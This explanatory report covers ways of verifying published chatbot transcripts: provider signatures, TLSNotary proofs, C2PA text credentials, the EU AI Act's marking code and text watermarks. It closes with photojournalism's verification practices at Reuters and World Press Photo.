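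If the provider signs only on request, the aide would probably have no signature to show, because the minister is unlikely to have asked for one. Brazile and Patel wouldn't have asked for one either. But a politician who wants to publish a chat as evidence has good reason to ask. Signing on request is therefore enough for the transcripts that politicians choose to publish, and it spares everyone else the risk that a signature will authenticate their leaked chats.

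If the app can sign old chats, someone who steals the password could get every chat in the account signed within minutes. The provider could prevent this by signing only new answers, as AEX does, or by asking for a second proof of identity and waiting a few days before signing an old chat. Neither measure would fully protect someone whose employer or partner pressures them to request a signature.

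If a provider signed everything, publishing its old signing keys would limit the damage. Suppose each key expires after 30 days and is then published. Journalists would have up to a month to check a new chat published by a candidate, and their dated records would remain useful afterward. A thief who copied three years of chats could prove only the last month's chats genuine. But an honest user publishing a chat from last year would need the provider to sign it again, which it could do only if it still had the original. Software that checks signatures would also have to reject expired keys, or forgers could use them to fool careless readers.

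A provider could use the approach from message franking to confirm a chat even after deleting it. The provider would give the user a stamp for each exchange, and the user would send back the text and the stamp if someone questioned the published copy.

If the provider confirms chats for anyone who submits them, a thief benefits as much as from a signature. If it requires the user's permission, neither the thief nor the minister's aide can get a chat confirmed without it. A court could still order the provider to answer, but a provider that had closed down or lost its secret key could no longer confirm anything.

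## TLSNotary, a proof that needs no help from the provider

AEX, VCT and the schemes borrowed from e-mail all require the provider to change its systems, which a politician can't make OpenAI or Anthropic do. TLSNotary is free software that lets a user prove what a website sent, even if the website doesn't cooperate. It adds a witness, called a notary, to the encrypted connection between the user and the site.

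TLSNotary (2025) traces the idea to an April 2013 post on a Bitcoin forum, which proposed it as a way to prove to a stranger that a bank transfer had been made. A research lab at the Ethereum Foundation now develops the software, and TLSNotary announced its first beta version on November 14, 2026.

### Why an encrypted session convinces only the user

Browsers connect to chatbot sites with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "s" in "https". A TLS session starts with a handshake, in which the site proves its identity with a certificate and the two sides agree on a session key. The site then encrypts everything it sends and adds a tag, a short code calculated from the data and the session key. The browser recalculates the tag to check that nobody changed the data on the way.

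Only the site and the user have the key, so the user can trust the tag, but other people can't because the user could have made it. Off-the-Record Messaging deliberately uses shared keys to make chats deniable, and TLS has the same effect as a by-product.

Suppose the session key is 12. To make the tag, the site takes the same toy hash as in the earlier examples, multiplies it by the key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. "Probably not." has a hash of 8, and 8 × 12 = 96, so its tag is 30. The campaign worker, who would prefer "Yes.", uses the same key to calculate a tag for it. "Yes." has a hash of 16, and 16 × 12 = 192, so its tag is 27. The worker can save a record with "Yes." and 27, which is what the site would have sent if the chatbot had said yes.

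### How the notary prevents forgery

TLSNotary gives the worker only part of the key until it is too late to cheat. Say the worker holds 5 and the notary holds 7, which add up to 12. A session then goes as follows:

- The worker's computer connects to the site. The worker and the notary carry out the handshake together using multi-party computation, a method that lets two computers calculate a result without showing each other their secret numbers. Each gets a share of the key, while the site has all of it.
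- They encrypt the question together. The notary never sees the text.
- The encrypted answer arrives with its tag, 30. The worker can't read it yet, but commits to it by fixing the encrypted data and tag with the notary.
- The notary releases its share. The worker now has the full key and can read "Probably not." The worker could also calculate the tag for "Yes.", but the notary already has a commitment to the other answer.
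- The notary signs an attestation, a statement that it took part in a real session, with commitments to what the two sides exchanged.

To cheat before the notary releases the 7, the worker would have to guess the tag for a false answer. A guess would succeed one time in 33 in the toy version, but real tags are far too long to guess.

*DECO* (2019), an academic design, follows the same order and likewise needs no special hardware or cooperation from the site. It can also prove a statement about the data, such as that a number is above some limit, without revealing the data.

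### Proving one answer and hiding the account name

Suppose a senator's staff want to publish an answer from an official account that can't create public links. A staff member can reopen the saved chat instead of repeating the conversation. The site then sends the stored text again, and a newspaper can act as notary for that session.

The staff member's request includes a login cookie, a code that anyone could use to get into the account. Suppose the site's response includes the account's e-mail address as well as the chat. The staff member publishes the question and answer but hides the cookie and the address. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the visible parts match the data the notary attested to, without revealing the rest.

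A reader's software then checks the newspaper's signature, that proof and the site's certificate, which shows that the session was with the real chatbot site. The staff member could reveal only the "@senate.gov" at the end of the address, to show that the account belonged to the Senate without revealing whose it was.

The worker could also mislead readers by hiding the word "not" or a whole exchange, so the software has to show where each gap is and how long it is. A gap of 20 characters could be a name, but one of 2,000 characters between a question and its answer would need an explanation.

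### What a proof costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) measured how long it takes to prove a request of 1 KB and a response of 2 KB, roughly a short question and an answer of a few paragraphs. The table gives the times in seconds for the browser version. It also covers a simpler design, described below, in which the notary carries the traffic.

| Simulated connection | Shared key | Notary carries the traffic |
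|---|---|---|
| Cable | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| Mobile 5G | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| Fiber | 4.8 | 1.4 |

With a shared key, uploading about 30 MB before the handshake takes most of the time on slow connections. At 5 megabits per second, the upload takes about 52 seconds. This is still an improvement on a 2021 version, which took 30 to 90 seconds and exchanged 50 to 100 MB, according to TLSNotary.

Proving what the user sends requires uploading much more data than proving what the site sends back. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* forecasts uploads of about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each KB the user sends and 40 KB for each KB the user receives. If a program that uses a chatbot's API must resend a 20 KB conversation with a question, the proof requires uploading about 225 MB, which takes about six minutes at 5 megabits per second. Reopening a saved chat of the same length takes a request of perhaps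 1 KB, so the upload is only about 36 MB and takes about one minute.

Hiding the account name adds a little time. If the user reveals the whole response, the software can give the notary the key to it and skip the zero-knowledge proof of its contents. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) reports that a 51 KB response then takes no longer than a 1 KB one. Hiding even one character of the 51 KB response makes the proof necessary and adds about three seconds.

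*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested TLSNotary on the APIs for Claude, GPT-4o and two Mistral models, as a way to show that the company running an AI agent had not tampered with its answers. With a very fast connection, a short question to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.46 seconds with a notary and 1.80 seconds without. By the 32nd message, the time had risen to 6.61 seconds because the program was resending a much longer conversation.

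Their first design used one long session and ran out of capacity after six messages. The program reached 32 messages by opening a new session for each one and preparing it while the previous session was still running. They also built a trading program that attached a proof to every decision Claude made.

Those tests didn't involve the chat websites most politicians would use. Reclaim Protocol, a company that offers a similar proof, has a template for ChatGPT's site that covers the account's e-mail address and memories but not the chats.

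### Letting the notary carry the traffic

In the faster design, which TLSNotary calls proxy mode, the notary's computer connects to the chatbot site, passes encrypted data between the site and the user, and keeps a copy that it can't read. The user has the full session key from the start but can't change the notary's copy.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains how the user then proves what the copy contains. The user and the site each end the handshake with a message calculated from a secret that only they know. The user gives a zero-knowledge proof that the same secret produces the two messages and the session key. The notary then checks that the tags on the recorded answer match that key.

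The weak point is the connection between the notary and the site. If the user's accomplice controlled that connection, they could let the real handshake through and then replace the site's answer with a false one, since the user knows the key needed to encrypt and tag it. Attackers can sometimes gain such control by redirecting internet traffic. A campaign probably couldn't manage this against a newspaper, but a government whose state media wanted to publish a false chat might.

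Traffic carried by the notary also reaches the site from the notary's internet address instead of the user's, and many sites block data-center addresses. With a shared key, the user connects directly and the visit looks ordinary, although unusual timing might reveal the notary's involvement. Reclaim Protocol's *Proxying Is Enough* argues for having the notary carry the traffic anyway, partly because phones have little computing power and bandwidth to spare. Either design is fast enough for most political chats, so the shared key is the better choice for a politician who expects the result to be disputed.

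Some tools skip the cryptography and just record the text. IOProof passes API requests to the provider, stores the question and answer, and publishes a hash that covers them. In *Your AI Chatbot Said What?*, IOProof's developer, AlekBlom, describes it as needing "zero trust", but a campaign that ran its own copy could record an invented answer, and the hash would still match. Sigill, a browser extension that timestamps chats on the user's own computer, has the same problem.

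A recorder inside secure hardware is fast and harder to tamper with. Grigor and colleagues found that one added at most about 20 percent to request time. TLSNotary reports that Peer, a payment service, switched from TLSNotary's kind of proof to secure hardware and cut the time from about thirty seconds to less than one second. But the recorder handles readable text, including passwords, so both the user's privacy and the proof depend on the hardware being secure.

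### Who should be the notary

If the notary and the user collude, they can invent a whole session, and outsiders can't detect the forgery mathematically. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) says a proof is "checked by whoever trusts the verifier that witnessed it". A campaign that acts as its own notary therefore proves nothing to anyone else. A notary can't be added after the session either, because by then the user has the full key.

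A newspaper is a sensible choice of notary because its readers rely on it not to invent quotations. It would lose a lot by signing a false chat, and it can check the result without trusting anyone else because it took part in the session. An election authority could offer the service to all parties on the same terms. But in some countries the governing party controls both the authority and much of the press, so the opposition would have good reason to want a notary abroad.

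With a shared key, the notary learns when the session took place, how much data each side sent and how many times they went back and forth. It doesn't learn what they wrote or which site the user visited. If it carries the traffic, it also learns the site. A newspaper acting as notary would usually know which campaign had asked for its help, so its logs could show that the campaign had prepared proofs it never published. The newspaper and the campaign should agree beforehand on how long to keep those logs and who can see them.

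Using several notaries makes collusion harder. Readers could insist on attestations from two newspapers with opposite politics, so that a campaign would have to corrupt both. Splitting one notary's role among several organizations would be stronger still, but the TLSNotary project says this isn't practical yet, so each notary needs its own session. That works for a saved chat, which the staff can reopen once with each notary, but not for a new answer, which may come out differently each time.

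Grigor and colleagues point out that someone who steals a notary's signing key can also forge sessions. If a notary serves everyone, a thief who gets into a senator's account can use it to authenticate the stolen chats, because the notary can't see them and so can't refuse them. A newspaper that runs a notary could at least limit the service to people it has identified.

### Saved chats, live questions and hidden context

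Live chats are awkward to notarize because chatbot sites send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. If the notary releases its share of the key only at the end, the user sees nothing until the answer is complete. Users can avoid this wait by reopening a saved chat and notarizing that, but this also lets them ask the question many times in private and notarize only the best answer.

A newspaper could demand to witness the question being asked live, in a new chat. An answer that the model gives 2 percent of the time would then usually not appear, and the newspaper's log would record any repeated attempts. The staff could still have tried different wordings beforehand.

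Hidden context is harder to rule out on a chat website. The site's servers add it after the question arrives, so it never passes through the notarized session, and the notary would also vouch for a sentence that the hidden context had told the model to say. The staff could notarize the settings page to show that the custom instructions were empty, but they might have deleted the instructions just before doing so. Notarizing that page immediately before and after a live question would be more convincing.

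The API is better in this respect because the request contains the user's system prompt and, usually, all the earlier turns. If the staff reveal everything except their account's access code, readers can see nearly all the text that could have shaped the answer. As with AEX, though, the staff could have made up some of the chatbot's earlier answers.

Changes to a site can also stop the method from working. TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. In 2026, PSE, the lab that develops TLSNotary, listed its work on version 1.3 as paused. If a chatbot site stopped accepting 1.2, nobody could notarize new sessions there until the lab finished that work. Smaller changes, such as moving the account name to a different part of the response, would require updating the tools that find and hide it. Existing proofs would remain valid.

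Providers might object too. Websites commonly forbid automated copying, and a login from a newspaper's server could look like account theft. The staff should read the provider's terms first, especially if the notary will relay the traffic.

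## Content credentials for text and the EU marking code

TLSNotary works even if a provider won't sign its chats. The European Union instead regulates the providers. Since December 2, 2026, it has required every company that offers a chatbot there to mark the text its system writes, so that software can recognize it as AI-generated.

An AI provider can mark its text with a content credential, a signed record attached to the text that can reveal a single changed word. It can also use a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. A watermark survives most changes, so finding one doesn't show that the text is unaltered. The EU's rules rely on watermarks for ordinary chat answers, so the rules do little to help the public check whether a politician has quoted a chatbot accurately.

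### What a manifest contains

Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). People mostly know them from photographs, and some cameras now create them. Their signed record is called a manifest.

A manifest starts with assertions, which are statements by whoever made or edited the content. The manifest must record whether the content is new or an edited version of something else. If an AI model wrote the content, the manifest marks it as "created" and adds a code for AI-generated media. The manifest can also list ingredients, which are other material used in the content. One kind of ingredient is anything someone gave the AI model, such as a prompt.

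The manifest also contains a hash of the content, which ties the manifest to that exact text or picture. The signer adds a digital signature, so nobody can alter the statements or the hash unnoticed. When someone edits the content, their software can add a new manifest that refers to the old one. The software can also remove a private detail from the old manifest, but the new one has to record the removal.

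Readers have only the signer's word for all these statements, including that a model wrote the text, whether the signer is OpenAI or a campaign. How much a manifest proves about a chat also depends on what the provider includes. If it includes only the answer, the manifest covers the answer's origin and integrity. If it also included the question, the earlier turns and the system prompt as ingredients, the manifest would prove about as much as an AEX signature over a complete request, but C2PA doesn't require providers to include them.

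### Hiding a manifest in plain text

An image file can hold extra data, but text copied from a chat window is only a string of characters. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification therefore includes a way to write the manifest in invisible characters.

These characters, called variation selectors, are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use. A variation selector normally follows a visible character and determines which form of it appears, such as a plain or a colored heart. Unicode has 256 of them, and a byte has 256 possible values, so each byte of the manifest can become one invisible character.

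Encypher, a company that sells signing services and describes itself as an author of the text specification, publishes free software that puts the manifest's invisible characters after the last visible character. These characters start with a fixed marker that checking software can look for. Copying the whole text also copies the manifest.

With its certificates, the manifest may be several thousand bytes long, so even a two-word answer could carry several thousand invisible characters. A website that counted them toward a 280-character limit on posts would reject the answer.

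To check the text, the reader's software finds the marker, turns the invisible characters back into bytes and removes those characters from the text. It then hashes what is left and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. The documentation for one such program, *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, explains that the software first puts the text into a standard form, because pasted text may encode the same character differently. For example, "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. This step doesn't undo every harmless change, so the hash no longer matches if a word processor replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones.

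### One answer, copied six ways

Suppose the provider has attached a manifest to the answer "Probably not." In the toy system used earlier, the hash of these words is 8 and the provider's signature is 2, so the manifest contains both numbers. (A real signature would also cover the manifest's statements.)

The table shows what the reader's software finds after the campaign worker copies the answer in different ways.

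| What the worker does | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Copies the whole answer | A valid manifest signed by the provider |
| Copies it and changes "not" to "so" | A manifest whose hash, 8, doesn't match the text, which now gives 26 |
| Copies only the word "Probably" | No manifest, because the invisible characters come after "not." |
| Retypes the answer | No manifest |
| Photographs the screen | No manifest from the provider |
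| Pastes two signed answers into one document | An error, because the document has more than one manifest |

A mismatch shows that the text has changed since the provider signed it, though the change may be harmless, such as a straight quotation mark turned into a curly one. A reader can learn almost nothing from a missing manifest, because it will be missing both when an honest person photographs the screen and when a forger changes a word and deletes the invisible characters, which takes seconds with the right software.

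Because of the error in the last row, a politician can't paste a whole conversation into one document and have it pass the check if the provider signed each answer separately. The provider would have to sign the conversation as a single text, and then an excerpt from it would fail the check.

The worker could also delete the provider's manifest and add a new one signed with the campaign's own certificate. The signature would be valid, and the manifest could state that ChatGPT wrote the altered text, so readers need to see who signed it. C2PA describes a similar trick in which someone replaces a video's original manifest to pass off old footage of civil unrest as recent.

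The word "valid" can mislead because some software checks only part of what a fact-checker needs. Encypher's software has a function that reports whether a document is "well-formed", but it checks only the manifest's structure, so text with a changed word could pass. The other program doesn't check signatures or certificates at all, according to its documentation. A fact-checker needs software that checks the text, signature and certificate as well as the structure.

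### The objection from Unicode

The method also conflicts with the Unicode standard, which specifies how variation selectors may combine with other characters. A long string of them that encodes a signed record doesn't follow those rules. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) wrote that the characters are valid but that C2PA uses them in a "non-conformant way". They acknowledged that the relevant section of the standard doesn't explicitly mention conformance, and asked whether the standard is clear enough.

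The committee had recently considered a proposal for two new invisible characters that would mark text as AI-generated. Its members generally agreed with an objection that such information belongs in a layer above the text. Invisible control characters can interfere with searching and with how software displays a script. Unicode has already abandoned several similar ideas, including invisible tags for a text's language.

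C2PA defends its use of variation selectors by saying that they are designed not to be visible and that programs can still handle the result as plain text. Constable and Hadley partly agree. They write that the committee's earlier objections probably wouldn't have been an adequate response, because C2PA recommends placing the manifest where it is unlikely to disturb searching or display. They made no proposal but suggested a formal relationship between the two organizations. C2PA kept the method in version 2.4.

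Other software follows Unicode's rules more strictly than C2PA does, so a program that cleans up pasted text may delete the credential's long run of variation selectors. It may treat them as junk or remove them for security, since people can hide other messages the same way. C2PA warns that platforms routinely remove or damage the metadata of other files, for example when a social media site resizes a picture.

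### Better places for a manifest

*Crate c2pa_unstructured_text* says the specification advises using invisible characters only where no other method is feasible. A publisher can put a web page's manifest in the page's code or link to a copy stored elsewhere. In computer code and similar files, they can put the manifest in a visible block of text inside a comment.

A politician's office could use the web page method to publish a transcript, but the office's signature would show only that it had published the page. If the provider had also signed the chat, the office could list the signed chat as an ingredient, and readers could check both signatures.

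C2PA also has a way to find a manifest that has been separated from its content. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in a public database, along with a fingerprint of the content. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint stays similar after small changes, so someone who finds the text without its manifest can search for a near match. If the worker had changed "not" to "so" in a long answer, the search might return the original's manifest, and a person could then notice that the hash in it didn't match the altered text. C2PA recommends that a person review such matches.

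For private chats, a database like this would have to be voluntary. C2PA suggests letting people remove or redact their records and decide which ones the public can search. A campaign worker who had altered an answer would have good reason to keep the original out of the database.

### What the law requires and since when

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can read, so that anyone with the right tool can tell that an AI system produced or altered them. The Act doesn't mention C2PA, but it requires the marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible.

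This duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave systems that were on the market before that date until December 2 to comply (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) summarizes draft guidelines under which the Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. That would include the companies behind the large American chatbots. Ordinary editing, such as correcting spelling or grammar, generally doesn't trigger the marking requirement. If a politician writes a speech and has Claude correct the punctuation, Anthropic would not normally have to mark the text.

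The law leaves the technical details open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts and published on June 10, fills in many of them. Following the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that companies can rely on it to show that they comply with the law. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the authorities that its own methods are good enough.

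### The Code's treatment of text

The Code requires two layers of marking for most content. The first is metadata that the provider has to sign and timestamp, stating whether an AI system generated or altered the content. The second is a watermark that people can't perceive. The Code doesn't name a standard for the metadata, but IPTC, an organization that sets technical standards for news, thinks C2PA's is the only one that meets the Code's description.

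The Code's rules for text depend on its format. Text in a PDF, a Word document or a web page is "containerised", and such files can hold metadata. Text outside such files is "free-form", and the Code requires only a watermark for it because "free-form text cannot transport metadata". That is not literally true, because C2PA can embed metadata in free-form text as invisible characters. But those characters are easily lost, so the statement is still a reasonable basis for a rule.

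Constable and Hadley had expected at least Microsoft to argue that the law should exempt plain text. The final Code drops the metadata for plain text but keeps the watermark.

The distinction gives politicians a possible way to publish an AI chat that the public can check. If a provider lets users export a chat as a PDF, and follows the Code by signing the file's metadata under C2PA's standard, the manifest will contain a hash of the file. If anyone later changes a word, the file will no longer match the hash. The politician would have to publish the PDF itself, and the signature would cover the politician's question only if the file included it.

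The Code also encourages providers to add the name of the AI system, the company and the time, and allows them to add the model's version. The prompt is not among these details, and the Code tells providers to leave out "privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information" unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, had complained that an earlier draft acknowledged privacy concerns about watermarks and logs but not about signed metadata. This creates a conflict for chats, because the question is often both the most private part and the part readers most need in order to judge the answer. The exception for user requests is a sensible compromise, because a politician who wants to publish an exchange, for example, could ask for the question to be included.

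Providers may also keep logs of what their systems write. The Code lists logging as an optional method for text, but it can't replace marking. According to Mondaq, an earlier draft would have let providers rely on logs or fingerprints where neither metadata nor a watermark was reliable, and it gave text as the example.

Logging is the only one of the Code's methods for free-form text that could show exactly which words a chatbot wrote. A provider could store a hash of each answer, without keeping the text, and later confirm that a published answer matched. But the Code limits these logs to outputs and creates no general commitment to log prompts, so a match would not show which question the answer belonged to. Users also control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the data, so they could have the evidence deleted. These limits protect many private chats, which is probably worth the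 loss to fact-checkers.

### How a text watermark works

When a model writes, several next words are often acceptable, and watermarking software biases the choice among them to leave a pattern. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly raises the score of every token in the favored half before drawing the next token. The division changes with each token, so readers don't notice the bias.

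In the earlier example, "Probably" had a score of 2.5, "Yes" had −1.0, and the other two candidates had 1.35 and 1.0. If "Yes" and the candidate with 1.0 are in the favored half and the software adds 1 to each of their scores, the probability of "Probably" falls from 64 to 50 percent and that of "Yes" rises from 2 to 4 percent. A crude watermark can therefore change how often a model gives a rare answer. Other designs leave the scores alone and use the secret key to make the random draws, which keeps the probabilities the same on average.

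To detect the watermark, the provider's software repeats the division for each token and counts how many tokens were favored. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, usually about 93 to 107 will be favored by chance. If the software counts 140, the text almost certainly carries the watermark, because the chance of ordinary text having that many is less than one in ten million.

With 20 tokens, the same share would be 14, which happens by chance about 6 percent of the time. Short answers contain too few choices for a reliable test, so the Code exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. PPC Land reports that, under the Code, this limit is expected to fall as methods improve.

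The exemption is large for political chats, because the lines that politicians quote are often the shortest ones in a conversation. Claude's answer to Sanders about lobbying was only about a hundred tokens long, and the campaign worker's "Probably not" is far shorter.

Long answers can also have weak watermarks. If a model has to recite a law or repeat a sentence exactly, one token at each step has nearly all the probability, so the watermark's small boost to other tokens rarely changes which one is chosen. The detector could then miss text that the model wrote.

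### Why a watermark can't confirm a quotation

A watermark helps show whether an AI wrote a text. It can't show whether a particular AI gave exactly that answer to a particular question, which is what people checking a political transcript need to know.

Suppose a chatbot writes a 200-token answer with 140 favored tokens, and the worker deletes or replaces the word "not". In the design described above, replacing one token can affect only that token and the next, because the division depends on the token before. At worst the count falls to 138, and the detector still finds a clear watermark, whereas the manifest on the same text would have failed.

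Watermarks are meant to survive editing. The Code requires providers to design their marks, taken together, to withstand substituted words, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrasing, translation and screenshots, as far as this is technically feasible. That is sensible for catching a student or spammer who tries to disguise AI-written text, but it means readers can't use a mark that survives a changed word to detect the change.

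A watermark also contains no record of the question. The worker could ask for a 300-word essay arguing that the bill raises taxes, then publish it as the answer to "Would the bill raise taxes on a typical family?" In 2023, RT similarly treated a user-requested essay as evidence about Ukraine.

However, a watermark can help expose some conversations that were entirely made up. If a long answer is attributed to a model that always uses a strong watermark, and the provider's detector finds none, a forger may have written it by hand. The detector could be wrong, particularly if the model had few choices of wording, so this result should prompt further checks and doesn't prove forgery by itself.

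A watermark also harms privacy less than a signature does. If a thief publishes a candidate's chats about alcoholism, the watermark may suggest that a chatbot wrote the advice, but the candidate can still plausibly deny having asked for it, and the thief can't prove that the words are unaltered.

### The checking tool and its signed results

Providers that sign the Code have to offer a free tool that detects their marks. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users, except journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and public authorities. The tool has to delete submitted text as soon as the check is done. A provider that replaces its tool must make sure the new one still detects the old marks, and one that closes down has to give its tool to the authorities.

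Watermarks in free-form text, the kind that matters most for chats, are less reliable, so providers can limit the detector for them to verified experts, including journalists and fact-checkers. This is a reasonable precaution against false accusations, but ordinary readers would then have to rely on a newsroom to check a politician's transcript.

For now, a journalist who doesn't know which chatbot wrote a text has to try one detector after another. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that providers have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together. They could do this with a shared tool, a common way to send queries, or a public sign in the content showing which detector to use.

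Users can also download a digitally signed copy of the detector's result, which must include a hash of the submitted text, the time and an identifier for the tool. This is a good way for a newspaper to prove what it checked and when, but it could also be used to mislead people. The worker could change one word in a long answer, submit the altered version and receive a genuine signed result stating that the text contains the provider's watermark. The hash would match the altered text because it was computed from that version.

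A campaign could post this certificate next to its transcript as genuine cryptographic evidence for a false quotation. Providers could reduce the risk by stating on every result that the tool doesn't check whether anyone has edited the text. If they also kept a hash of each original answer, the tool could report whether the match was exact.

Readers will also have to rely on the providers' own claims about how well their detectors work. There are no agreed tests for text watermarks yet, so the Code lets companies use their own tests, subject to review by the authorities. Garina notes that signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the law, and that much depends on how the authorities judge these systems in practice.

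### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the Code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the Code covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google cites its work on C2PA's standard and its own watermark, SynthID. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor the Chinese company DeepSeek is on the list. Both must still obey the law if they offer their chatbots in the EU, but must show in some other way that their marks are adequate.

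The section for those who use AI systems to publish material has 192 signatories, many of which also signed the one for providers. The signatories include several news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, but no recognizable political party. Article 50(4) requires publishers to disclose that an AI system generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

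This rule would rarely expose a doctored chat, because a campaign that publishes an exchange with Claude already tells readers that an AI wrote the answers. The rule concerns people who pass off AI-written text as human writing. It doesn't require anyone to publish the question, the omitted turns or the custom instructions.

### California's law leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, is narrower. It requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. A later law postponed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the day the EU's marking duty took effect.

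A chat screenshot taken on an ordinary phone or computer doesn't fall under the Act just because it is an image. The Act could apply if someone used an image generator to draw a fake chat window. The picture would then have to carry the generator's hidden mark, and a detector might reveal that no chat app had displayed it. The campaign worker can easily avoid the mark by retyping the answer in a browser and taking an ordinary screenshot.

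## Camera signatures and raw-file checks in photojournalism

News organizations dealt with doctored digital photographs long before anyone doctored a chatbot's answer. They began with rules and human checkers, and camera makers later added digital signatures. Most of the campaign worker's tricks have a close equivalent in photography, so photojournalism's successes and failures suggest what could happen with signed chats.

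### Reuters withdraws 920 pictures

In August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, the news agency Reuters distributed a picture of smoke over Beirut by Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer who had altered it in Photoshop. According to Pinsent Masons' *Reuters reacts to doctored photos*, the blog Little Green Footballs questioned the picture, and a Reuters photographer in Canada saw the post and alerted the agency's editors. Reuters then found a second altered picture, which showed an Israeli F-16 dropping more flares than it really had.

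Hajj denied trying to deceive anyone. He said he had been removing dust marks from the first picture and had made mistakes because of bad lighting, according to a Reuters statement in CBS News' *More Questions About Middle East War Photos*. The second picture makes this hard to believe because it had added flares, which removing dust would not produce.

Reuters stopped working with Hajj and withdrew all 920 of his pictures from its database. The NZ Herald reported that Tom Szlukovenyi, the agency's global picture editor, called this a precaution. Reuters already knew that most of the pictures it had reviewed were unaltered.

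A longer version of the report, reprinted on the blog The Sanity Ranch (2006), helps explain how the altered pictures got past Reuters' editors. An editor in Beirut handled most of Hajj's work, but both altered pictures were among 43 that Hajj had sent straight to the global picture desk. In response, Reuters allowed only senior staff at that desk to edit pictures from the Middle East and had the editor-in-charge make the final check.

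The bloggers spotted the problem from the published picture alone, because Hajj had copied patches of smoke and the same shapes appeared several times. A retyped chatbot answer leaves no such traces, so a senior editor would be no better than a junior one at detecting the change from a screenshot.

### Comparing contest entries with raw files

World Press Photo, a foundation in Amsterdam that runs a large annual photojournalism contest, asks photographers for the raw file instead of relying on the finished picture. A raw file holds the data from the camera's sensor before software turns it into an ordinary picture.

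World Press Photo's *Verification process* sets out the rules for its 2026 contest. Photographers whose work reached the later rounds had about four weeks to send their original files. If the camera had saved a picture only as a JPEG, a common compressed format, they had to send at least seven frames: the entry, three taken before it and three after. Anyone who did not send the files was eliminated.

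Two independent analysts then compare each original with the entry. Lars Boering, a former head of the foundation, said in All About Photo's *What happened at the World Press Photo contest* that they line up the two versions on a screen and flip between them, which quickly shows whether anything has been added or removed.

Photographers may adjust a picture's colors and crop it to remove unimportant details. They may not add, remove or rearrange anything inside the frame, or darken part of a picture until something in it disappears. The table shows how many entries broke these rules in five World Press Photo contests. The figures come from the foundation's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016), its 2017 report, *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018) and *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024).

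| Contest | Entries analyzed | Excluded for adding or removing something | Excluded for changes in tone or color | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 22 or 26 | 17% or 19% |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 | 27% |

The 2016 report lists four exclusions for changed hues, but it is unclear whether they are among the other 22. The reports for 2019 and 2020 give the number of excluded photographers (34 and 33) and requests for originals (440 and 341), but not how many entries the analysts checked, so they don't provide a comparable share.

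In 2014, World Press Photo disqualified 8 percent of final entries for manipulation, according to British Journal of Photography's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*. The share rose to 20 percent in 2015, and better checking may explain much of the increase. Boering said that the analysts examined every picture at that stage for the first time in 2015, and had previously examined only suspicious ones.

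Only 6 percent of the entries in 2024 had something added or removed, about half the share in 2015, so the high figure for 2024 doesn't show that photographers had become less honest either. The other violations were of the rules on tone, which leave more room for judgment. Two of those entries had overused an AI tool that removes graininess, because the tool adds new detail at its maximum setting.

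iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries* called the entries excluded in 2015 "faked" in its headline. That was too strong for most of them. The foundation's reports describe photographers removing shadows, spots of reflected light and small objects at the edge of the frame, and they found no intention to mislead the jury about what a picture meant. Boering told TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* that many photographers apologized in 2016, and several said they had sent the wrong file. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the changes were mostly too small to be worth a deliberate fraud.

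If checkers compare politicians' transcripts with provider logs, they will probably find many minor changes, such as a corrected typo or a missing greeting. They would need a rule for distinguishing these from changes that alter the meaning, such as a deleted "not". World Press Photo automatically excludes any entry with added or removed content but lets a jury decide about tonal changes.

The comparison can't detect staging, because the raw file of a staged scene shows the same scene as the entry. In 2017 a photographer accused one of the prizewinners of staging pictures for a story about Iran. World Press Photo hired Santiago Lyon, a former director of photography at the Associated Press, to investigate. Lyon spent hours interviewing five people who knew how the prizewinner had taken the pictures, and also spoke at length with the accuser and the accused. The complaint covered 23 pictures,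 but the foundation could investigate only the six in the winning story.

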